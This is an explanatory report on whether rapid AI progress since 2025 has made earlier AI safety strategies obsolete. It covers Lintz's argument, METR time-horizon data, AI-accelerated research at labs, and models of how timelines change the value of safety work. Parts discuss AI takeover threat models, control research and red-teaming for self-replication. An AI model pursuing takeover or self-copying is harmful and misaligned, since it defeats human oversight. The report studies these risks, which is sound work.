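# Has rapid AI progress made older AI safety strategies obsolete? The arguments and the evidence

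## The strategies in place before 2025 and the claim that they were out of date

AI safety is the work of preventing severe harm from advanced AI systems, whether people misuse them or the systems act against their makers' intentions. The field includes technical researchers, policy analysts, company employees and campaigners, who between 2022 and 2024 focused much of their effort on governments and the few companies that build the strongest models. In January 2025 Alex Lintz, who writes on AI governance, argued that recent events had made many of the field's strategies obsolete. Other writers have since made similar arguments about priorities, alliances, company promises and relations with China, while others have replied that faster progress changes less than it seems to.

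### What advocates feared

Much of the worry concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, though definitions vary. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI well beyond the best people in nearly every field. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a legislative analysis, opens with a statement by current and former employees of leading AI companies. They described risks ranging from entrenched inequality and misinformation to a loss of control over autonomous systems that could lead to human extinction.

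Many advocates also expected AI to move past human level quickly. The essay *The Problem* uses the board game Go as a precedent. Within a year, programs went from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. AlphaGo Zero, which learned from scratch without any human games, far surpassed every human player in three days. If general AI follows the same course, precautions have to be ready before human-level systems arrive. Timelines, the field's word for a person's probability distribution over when AGI or another named level of AI will arrive, then matter a great deal.

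### What they were doing about it

A model's weights are the numerical parameters that training adjusts, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model. Compute is the computing work used to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). By 2023 only a few companies could afford the compute needed for a frontier model (one of the most capable models at a given time), so those companies were an obvious starting point for safety strategies.

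In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary pledges by AI companies. The fact sheet, preserved in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the signatories. Eight more companies joined in September. The full text, in the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023), covers the protection of unreleased model weights and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The red-teaming covers biological and cyber risks and a model's capacity to copy itself. The pledges on outside testing and published safety reports apply only to major public releases of models more powerful than any already on the market.

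The companies meant these pledges to last until regulation on the same issues came into force. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) calls them a "bridge to government action", and Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS wrote in its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that they had to lead to binding rules. The strategy therefore needed a government willing to make those rules, and it needed the most dangerous models to be visible to the public. Some companies went further and published safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they take at each level of dangerous capability.

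Chips offered another point of control. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment sold to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) cites military systems, surveillance and human rights abuses as reasons for the controls, but not AI safety. *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, from the think tank CSIS, describes four interlocking parts of the rules, which cut China off from high-end AI chips, American chip design software, American chipmaking machines, and American components for building such machines. China's leading chipmaker had only just begun mass production of a type of chip that Intel had made since 2014.

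Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had set out the thinking a few weeks earlier in a speech quoted in ChinaTalk's *new chip export controls explained*. He dropped the older aim of staying a couple of generations ahead and said the US "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". Some safety advocates thought a large enough lead would let a country slow down near AGI and work out how to build it safely without falling behind. That plan assumed that frontier models would need more compute than China could get, that the lead would be measured in years, and that there would be enough time for the controls to take effect.

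A third group of advocates worked on law. President Biden signed an executive order on safe and trustworthy AI in October 2023, and the European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener wrote, shows most clearly what safety-minded drafters wanted. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It also applied to models that a developer made by fine-tuning one of these (training it further on additional data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. The bill aimed to prevent mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage; comparable damage from an AI acting with little human oversight;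 and other harms of similar gravity.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build the means to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol with a testing procedure. Before using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable one of these harms. This requirement covered internal deployment, a company's use of a model in its own work before or without public release, whereas the 2023 pledges depended on release. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. The bill would not have applied where a federal law or order overrode state laws on the same matter, which is known as federal preemption.

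Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Both houses passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to the threshold. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. Almost four months later, a cheap Chinese model brought the same worry into the news. Newsom accepted that California should act before a catastrophe, and he pointed to the guidance that the federal US AI Safety Institute was preparing. Senator Wiener's office replied that voluntary commitments are unenforceable and that Congress was paralysed, which left the companies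 under no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

The US institute was part of an international effort that began in Britain. Chatham House's *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025) recounts how the UK government coordinated the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which both the US and China joined, and launched the first national AI safety institute. Institutes and summits could do little unless governments, above all the American one, wanted to cooperate. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider the US institute's guidance, so the bill and the veto both relied on a body whose future depended on the next administration.

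Technical researchers worked on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), control (keeping a system from doing damage even if its goals are wrong) and interpretability (finding out how a model reaches its outputs). This research can take years to produce useful results, and researchers outside AI companies also need access to models that resemble the strongest ones.

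The least visible strategy was to build relationships with officials in Washington and try to persuade them privately. This work leaves few public traces, and the description here comes from Lintz. By his account, many people in AI governance were preparing for business as usual. They expected another Democratic administration, or had built their plans around one because it seemed more likely to regulate.

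### Lintz's argument

In *The Game Board has been Flipped* (2025), Lintz argued that seven developments were together "enough to render many existing AI governance strategies obsolete", and probably some technical ones too. He published the post on 28 January 2025 on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where the AI safety community debates its priorities. Donald Trump had taken office eight days earlier, and the chipmaker Nvidia had lost about $600 billion in market value the day before the post as investors reacted to DeepSeek R1, a low-cost Chinese model.

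Lintz began with timelines. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both said they expected AGI within three years, and the forecaster Ajeya Cotra had moved her median date for the automation of nearly all remote work at least five years earlier since 2023. The estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was roughly 2030, down from 2040 in early 2023, though Lintz noted that it had moved little in recent months. He concluded that plans needing several years of work should be given much less weight. He argued that even someone who sees only a 30 percent chance of AGI within four years might make that scenario a top priority, because it would come first and because preparing for it often sacrifices little if AGI comes later. Later writers discuss this in terms of leverage, meaning how much good a given effort does if a particular timeline turns out to be correct.

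The second development was the Trump presidency. Lintz thought that policies designed under Biden needed to be completely rethought, since the community had few if any allies near the new administration. He still saw some hope in Trump, who had sounded concerned about AI in an interview and, as a Republican, might be better placed to negotiate a treaty with China. He also didn't want to write off the Democrats, giving them a 70 percent chance of winning the House in 2026 and even odds of taking the presidency in 2028.

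Two of the developments were technical. OpenAI's o1 model had shown the value of inference scaling, which means getting better answers by using more compute when running a model rather than when training it. Lintz expected this to put the best capabilities out of reach of ordinary users. It might also slow the step from AGI to ASI somewhat, because a company could run fewer copies of an AI researcher at once. DeepSeek had then reproduced the o1 approach at much lower cost and released the result as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Lintz had previously heard that China was about two years behind the US, but he now estimated that it would need about 3 to 12 months to match US capabilities. He also assumed that China would be able to steal American weights. For both reasons, he doubted any plan that had the US pull far ahead and then slow down.

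The fifth item was spending. OpenAI and its partners planned to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years through a venture called Stargate, although Lintz pointed out that they did not yet have the money. If compute was most of what AGI required, OpenAI might get well ahead of its competitors. The US government's growing interest in the build-out also made influence in Washington more valuable.

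He called his sixth development, more internal deployment, speculative. Companies might keep their best models to themselves for longer, to speed up their own research or to hide their progress from rivals and foreign governments. Outsiders would then know less about the state of the art, and a law that applied only at release could miss the most dangerous systems. The seventh development was that the press hardly mentioned extinction risk when it covered DeepSeek and Stargate, even though a public statement on that risk had drawn prominent signatories and wide coverage not long before.

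Lintz made most of the connections in the following table himself. He did not discuss the 2023 pledges or the safety institutes by name, so those two rows extend his points about release-based rules and work with Europe.

| Strategy | Assumption | Development said to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary company commitments | Companies release their most dangerous models publicly, and binding law follows | Internal deployment; the Trump presidency |
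| Export controls and a US lead | China cannot get enough compute for frontier AI, and the US stays years ahead | DeepSeek; short timelines |
| Rules triggered by training compute | Only very expensive training produces dangerous models | DeepSeek |
| Rules triggered by public release | Danger begins when a model reaches the public | Internal deployment |
| National legislation on the model of SB 1047 | Congress and the president are willing to regulate | The Trump presidency |
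| European rules, safety institutes and summits | The US cooperates or follows Europe's example | The Trump presidency |
| Long-term technical research outside companies | Years remain, and outsiders can study models close to the best | Short timelines; internal deployment |
| Private persuasion of officials | Advocates know the people in power, who are open to regulation | The Trump presidency; little public discussion of the risk |

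He therefore listed several strategies that now looked less likely to work: working with the EU and UK, international agreements not designed with Trump in mind, a national version of SB 1047, and near-term appeals to the American left. He made only a "small update" against controlling compute, which he still called a very important lever. He thought the weaker American lead made an international agreement much more important, but he could not tell whether one had become more likely.

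He proposed replacing the old plans with a list that put public communication near the top, especially with the general public and a right-leaning elite. This meant demonstrating dangerous AI behaviour, doing media work, making a good film about AI catastrophe and building a mass movement. He told researchers to consider jobs at the leading companies, where the strongest models were, and policy people to build contacts in the Trump administration and draft proposals that fit its interests. He also suggested developing ideas for preventing power grabs with advanced AI, using AI tools more widely in safety work, and making risky investments that would pay off if timelines were short, providing money for work at the critical moment.

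The post's opening is much bolder than the rest. Lintz labelled nearly every set of consequences "tentative" and warned that the shift toward short timelines might be partly due to groupthink. He described his recommendations as far more speculative than his account of events, and wrote that he had not yet examined them in depth and expected many of his views to change.

Readers of the LessWrong copy began debating at once. One argued that DeepSeek should lengthen AI timelines, because investors have less reason to pay for the next advance if a rival can copy a product by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Another questioned whether companies were holding models back for longer, and estimated that OpenAI had GPT-4 for about seven months before releasing it in 2023 and that Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Sonnet for between two and nine months before release.

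People who agreed that circumstances had changed also disagreed about how to respond. Ten days after Lintz, Chatham House wrote that DeepSeek had upset assumptions about who could build powerful AI and that Trump had abandoned Biden's approach to regulation. Lintz had taken the same events as a reason to spend less effort on Europe, but Chatham House expected an American retreat to leave a gap in safety leadership and urged the UK and the EU to fill it.

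## Whether AI progress has been as fast as the argument assumed

Lintz's argument in *The Game Board has been Flipped* began with forecasts of when AGI would arrive. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected it by about early 2028, and the Metaculus estimate stood near 2030. It is too early to judge either forecast, but nearly two years of measurements are now available for comparison.

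People on both sides of the debate tend to treat three claims as one: AI systems have become much more capable, AGI is near, and AI is quickly changing the economy. Each could be true without the next. The measurements support the first claim well, don't settle when AGI will arrive, and so far offer little support for the third.

### The length of task a model can complete

The most quoted measure comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take on tasks that a model completes with 50% success. METR first times human experts on software and research tasks. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the original tasks took humans between one second and 16 hours. METR then runs each model about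 eight times on every task and, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. A model with a three-hour horizon is therefore predicted to complete about half of the tasks that take an expert three hours, though the model itself may work for more or less time than that.

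The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. The table shows later figures, most of them from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the last from *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, in the newsletter Faster, Please!

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
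| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | December 2025 | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | early 2026 | roughly 16 hours |

From o1 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew eighteenfold in fourteen months, doubling every three and a half months. At the older pace, it would have been less than three hours for Opus 4.6. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, but even 5 hours would mean a doubling time of just under five months. On this measure, progress after January 2025 was faster than the long-run trend.

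METR was also running out of tasks hard enough to measure the newest models. It can find a model's limit only if the model fails some tasks, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. METR (2026) had moved to a new task suite in January and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, but by May Mythos Preview had reached the top of the range the suite could measure. Lee reports that METR's staff had already urged readers not to put too much trust in the newest estimates.

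In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier plot and reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did much worse where success depends on judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Lintz had anticipated this divide. He thought the path to superhuman performance was clear for tasks with definite right or wrong answers, but was less sure about writing quality and other work without clear answers.

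The time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. An employer who needs dependable work would care more about the 80% figure.

The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flat stretch covers most of the distance between GPT-4 and o1, so METR's chart probably exaggerates progress before Lintz's post more than progress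 after it.

Witkin's criticism in *Against the METR graph* is broader. METR's tasks can all be scored automatically, involve no other agents, and seldom require a model to use limited resources well. He also objects that METR timed a small, biased sample of its own peers, and he concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. These are good reasons not to treat a 12-hour horizon as a day and a half of an employee's work, but they do less to explain why the horizon has risen, since successive models faced much the same kind of task.

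### Exams, mathematics and a combined index

Other tests also show rapid progress. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, compares scores from the start of 2025 with scores from that autumn. The best systems went from about 5 to 25 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, and from about 10 to 25 percent on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. These gains came largely without bigger training runs, which matters for low-cost competitors and for laws that count training compute.

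The FrontierMath figures also show how easy it is to misjudge the starting point. In January 2025, Lintz cited a score of 25 percent for OpenAI's o3, while noting some controversy about it. Bengio and his co-authors put the leading score at about 10 percent at that time and at 25 percent only in the autumn. Part of the evidence for short timelines may therefore have credited AI with a level of performance that it reached most of a year later.

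A more striking claim about mathematics came in November 2026, when the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in the field. He added that Anthropic had cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. One commentator's account is weak evidence for such a large claim. Even if the claim is true, the advance is in the kind of work where a machine can check the answer.

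The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) tries to avoid the limits of any single test by combining many benchmarks into one score. Equal steps on the index are meant to reflect exponential growth in capability. Ramez Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among the models METR had tested, about five points corresponded to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the strongest models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This extrapolation assumes that the link between index points and task length holds beyond the tasks on which METR measured it.

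### AI that speeds up AI research

All these trends could speed up if AI systems take over improving AI. Each model would then help produce the next one sooner, a process called recursive self-improvement. This possibility matters more to Lintz's argument than any benchmark record, because it could shorten the time left for every strategy.

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. Scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR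 was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a blog account of the assessment. It is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with the frontier. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding doesn't directly contradict METR, which ruled out only training compute, but it makes the 80 percent figure harder to accept without seeing the reasoning behind it.

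Outsiders can't see most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defending the decision. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR itself warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

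Anthropic's estimates rose during the autumn. In a public report in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the system card it published with Claude Opus 5.5, and at 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5. Mowshowitz gives both figures in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and explains that METR reached 1.9 by adding newer internal models. He concedes that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace, so the case for a sustained doubling rests partly on systems that nobody outside Anthropic can test.

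Staff surveys add little evidence about the pace of AI progress. Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's survey for its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. A person can also write code much faster without speeding up the company's research by as much, because the company still has to wait for experiments to finish.

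OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often the company's agents succeed at actual research tasks. From March to October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates varied widely by type of work, with 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI concluded that people remain central to its research.

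Two METR experiments help estimate the size of the effect. In July, METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. Volunteers had competed on the same task since 2024. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the two best models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved improvements of about 1 and 1.5 percent, while human contributors spent an estimated $2,500 for each percent. The test was hard because the volunteers had already found most of the easy savings, but research at the frontier is often like that too.

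The other experiment gave people AI help. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants were randomly assigned Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and had eight hours to make a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is good evidence that newer models help more on a task with a clear score, but the pilot covers only one task and doesn't measure how much faster a whole research programme would go.

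### How near AGI is

Anthropic's assessment moved some forecasters towards earlier dates. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and found that Claude might lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly approach full automation by the end of that year. OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That is a couple of months after the end of the three-year period that Altman and Amodei gave for AGI, and an AI researcher could still be much worse than most people at other work.

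Naam thinks such extrapolations rest on the wrong data. Using the companies' internal figures, he calculates that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on real tasks that take people about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to account for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates that convert ECI scores into METR horizons are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. Some of this gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the project may be as much as ten times faster.

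If the gap stayed constant at a factor of 33, it would delay the forecasts by only about 20 months, because that is roughly five doublings at one every four months. Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. But OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, so progress looks much faster at 50% reliability than at 80%. A few months of data from one company aren't enough to show which pace will last.

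Whether AI progress has kept up with *AI 2027*, a scenario the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in 2025, depends on the measure. Mowshowitz judges that the pace at Anthropic doubled several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. Naam finds that the scenario overestimates the length of real tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100. Both can be right if AI is already a powerful research assistant but is still unreliable when it works on its own.

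The main question is whether skill at checkable tasks will carry over to judgment, such as choosing which research to pursue. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but was not confident in that conclusion. A longer time horizon can't settle this either. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that readers were wrong to take METR's trend as confirmation of AGI within five years. The evidence since then makes a date before 2030 easier to defend than in January 2025, but doesn't by itself make one likely.

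### What has changed in the economy

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, separated test results from practical effects and noted that models could not reliably handle even fairly low-skilled computer work such as remote executive assistance. Later models are far stronger, but some obstacles to using them are not technical. Lee points out that workplace tasks depend on other tasks and other people, that goals shift during a project, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. *Faster, Please!* responded to the Mythos record in May 2026 by arguing that greater autonomy would not by itself persuade large companies to hand over control. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the essay "AI as Normal Technology" on why such technologies spread slowly, was not surprised that models still struggle with open-ended work.

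AI companies are the exception to slow adoption. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026 at list prices, up 62 percent in a month. The median researcher said they would trade 30 percent of their team's compute to keep their coding agents for three months. These researchers build the next models, so AI could speed up its own development well before most businesses reorganise around it. Slow adoption elsewhere is therefore a good argument against forecasts of sudden mass unemployment, but a weak one against Lintz's worry that safety plans will run out of time.

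## How shorter timelines change what is worth doing

A safety project that needs five years does little good if AGI arrives in three. But even a large change in timelines usually reduces a plan's value without eliminating it.

### What delay costs

Suppose a plan takes d years to pay off and achieves nothing if AGI comes first. If T is the number of years until AGI, the plan keeps a share of its value equal to P(T > d), the probability that AGI takes longer than d years. The simplest forecast to work with is exponential, which means AGI has the same chance of arriving in each year that begins without it. If the median is m years, the share is 2^(−d/m).

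The table uses medians of fifteen and four years. Metaculus forecasters expected about fifteen years in early 2023. At the time of Lintz's post, four years was between the Metaculus estimate and the company heads' forecasts.

| Years until the plan pays off | Share of value kept, 15-year median | Share of value kept, 4-year median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
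| 10 | 0.63 | 0.18 |

If someone's median timeline shortens from 15 years to 4, a five-year plan loses about half its value and a ten-year plan almost three-quarters, while a one-year plan loses only an eighth. With a 15-year median, a five-year plan is better than a one-year plan if its results would be more than 1.2 times as valuable. With a 4-year median, they would have to be more than twice as valuable, which is still true of some long projects.

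Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who wrote a book about existential risk, applied this reasoning to his own work in *Broad Timelines* (2026). He estimates that a new book would take about five years to have an effect. He sees a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive before then, so the book would keep 80 percent of its expected value. By transformative AI, he means AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the pace of scientific progress. He guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to have an effect should stick with it about half the time, since a person's best option is often several times better than the next. Ryan Greenblatt, who replied to Ord, gives even odds that AI will fully automate AI research and development within five years. On his forecast, the same book would keep half its expected value.

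The result also depends on what counts as the deadline. In a footnote to *The Game Board has been Flipped*, Lintz suggested that human-level AI researchers might appear in 2027 without anything truly transformative happening until 2029. If a five-year plan can still succeed up to two years after AGI, it keeps 0.59 of its value rather than 0.42 when the median timeline to AGI is four years. Plans that produce benefits gradually also lose less value than plans that produce them all at the end.

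### Adding leverage

The calculation so far assumes that a successful project does the same amount of good whenever AGI arrives. Many people who focus on short timelines dispute this. They argue that if AGI comes soon, the danger will be greater and fewer people will be working to reduce it, so each person's effort will do more good.

Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill question that conclusion in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research. If AI does so by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely be responsible, governments will have prepared little, and AI will probably improve very fast afterwards. In the 2035 scenario, AI at today's level or above will have had a decade to spread through the economy, and the US will probably still lead, though China might.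 In the 2045 scenario, the two countries are about equally likely to lead. Taylor and MacAskill expect the later stages of progress to be slower in this last scenario, which might give people a long period to use human-level AI workers for safety work.

They separate two ways of doing good. Takeover impact comes from reducing the chance that AI systems seize control. Trajectory impact comes from making the future better if they don't, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup. Let p be the probability of avoiding a takeover and v the value of the future if there is none. The copy on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, puts v on a scale from 0, the value of the future after a takeover, to 1, the best future people could achieve. If an action raises p to p′ and v to v′, its benefit is:

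p′v′ − pv = (p′ − p)v + p′(v′ − v)

The first term is the takeover impact and the second is the trajectory impact. Lowering takeover risk by one percentage point therefore does more good when the future it protects would be better. People who argue about leverage often consider only how much they can reduce the risk and leave out v, the value of that future.

Taylor and MacAskill each estimated v for the three scenarios:

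| AI fully automates AI research by the end of | Taylor's estimate of v | MacAskill's estimate of v |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Each estimate multiplies four probabilities: that no group of fewer than 20 people takes control of nearly all the world's resources, that no other global catastrophe occurs, that people with good enough values hold power, and that those people think their values through correctly and reach workable bargains with people who hold different ones. Taylor's and MacAskill's estimates for the 2027 scenario differ almost fivefold, largely because Taylor gives a 57 percent chance that people with good enough values will hold power and MacAskill gives 16 percent.

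Their ratios are closer. The medium-timeline future is worth 29 percent more than the short-timeline future on Taylor's figures and 54 percent more on MacAskill's (30 to 50 percent in the note's summary). It is also worth 55 to 90 percent more than the long-timeline future. However, Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, and correcting this would lower the top of that range to about 75 percent.

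Taylor and MacAskill identify extreme concentration of power as the main drawback of short timelines, and the influence of authoritarian governments, such as China's, as the main drawback of long ones. But the difference in the first of the four probabilities, which covers the most extreme concentration, makes the medium-timeline future only 5 to 8 percent better than the short-timeline one. Most of the gap comes from the last two probabilities. Taylor describes her numbers for both as guesses, and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about the final one. They initially expected later AGI to lead to a better future. After the exercise, they thought that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily rank short timelines best.

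### The break-even point

Forethought deliberately left out how likely each scenario is, but anyone choosing a project has to include it. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives the short timeline a 30 percent chance and the medium one 40 percent, and that the future is worth 1.4 times as much on the medium timeline. Let r(short) and r(medium) be the amounts by which that person's work could reduce takeover risk in each case. Work aimed at the short timeline does more good if:

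0.30 × r(short) > 0.40 × 1.4 × r(medium)

The short-timeline work must then reduce risk by about 1.87 times as much as the medium-timeline work. If the medium-timeline work would cut takeover risk by one percentage point on the medium timeline, the short-timeline work has to cut it by almost 1.9 points on the short timeline. With the two authors' separate value ratios, this threshold ranges only from 1.7 to 2.1. It depends more on the odds of each scenario, falling to 1.4 if both are equally likely and rising to 4.7 if the short one has a 15 percent chance and the medium one 50 percent.

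Taylor and MacAskill do not estimate how much risk anyone could remove, but they give reasons why more time could raise or lower that amount. More time allows money, skills and staff to accumulate. The effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much of this work, has historically grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. At that rate, its resources would grow two- to sixfold over the eight years from 2027 to 2035. But governments and other donors would also have more time to act, so the danger would probably be lower and the best opportunities fewer. Six times as much money could easily achieve less than twice as much risk reduction.

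For trajectory work, such as efforts to prevent coups or protect public debate, the model instead tends to favor planning for longer timelines. This work achieves nothing lasting if AI takes over, and the authors think humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if AGI comes later. They can't tell whether people could improve the future by more or less on longer timelines, so they recommend only tentatively that people doing this work plan for dates such as 2045. Greenblatt says he finds this counterargument the most sympathetic, but he doubts that such a large share of the work should go to improving the future, or that this work has more leverage on long timelines.

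### Reasons to aim early or late

In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney considers how much a person can achieve on each timeline. He finds the reasons for acting on short timelines a bit stronger than those for acting on long ones, and suggests aiming for the date by which one gives AGI about a 30 percent chance of arriving. People with different forecasts would still do quite different things under this rule. With an exponential forecast, the date is about two years away for someone whose median is 4 years and almost eight years away for someone whose median is 15.

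There are two reasons to prioritise work on scenarios in which AGI comes soon. Fewer people will have had the chance to contribute by then, so each contribution counts for more. It is also easier to prepare for AI built by today's companies with today's methods than for AI that might follow a long slump and a change of approach.

Career growth and the time some projects need are reasons to plan for longer timelines. Many people in AI safety are still junior and will have more influence in ten years. Some projects, perhaps including certain international agreements, need many steps in sequence. Others, such as building a movement, depend on years of compounding growth that last-minute funding can't replace. Delaney adds that people who consider the Trump administration unusually unlikely to listen may do better to plan for later administrations.

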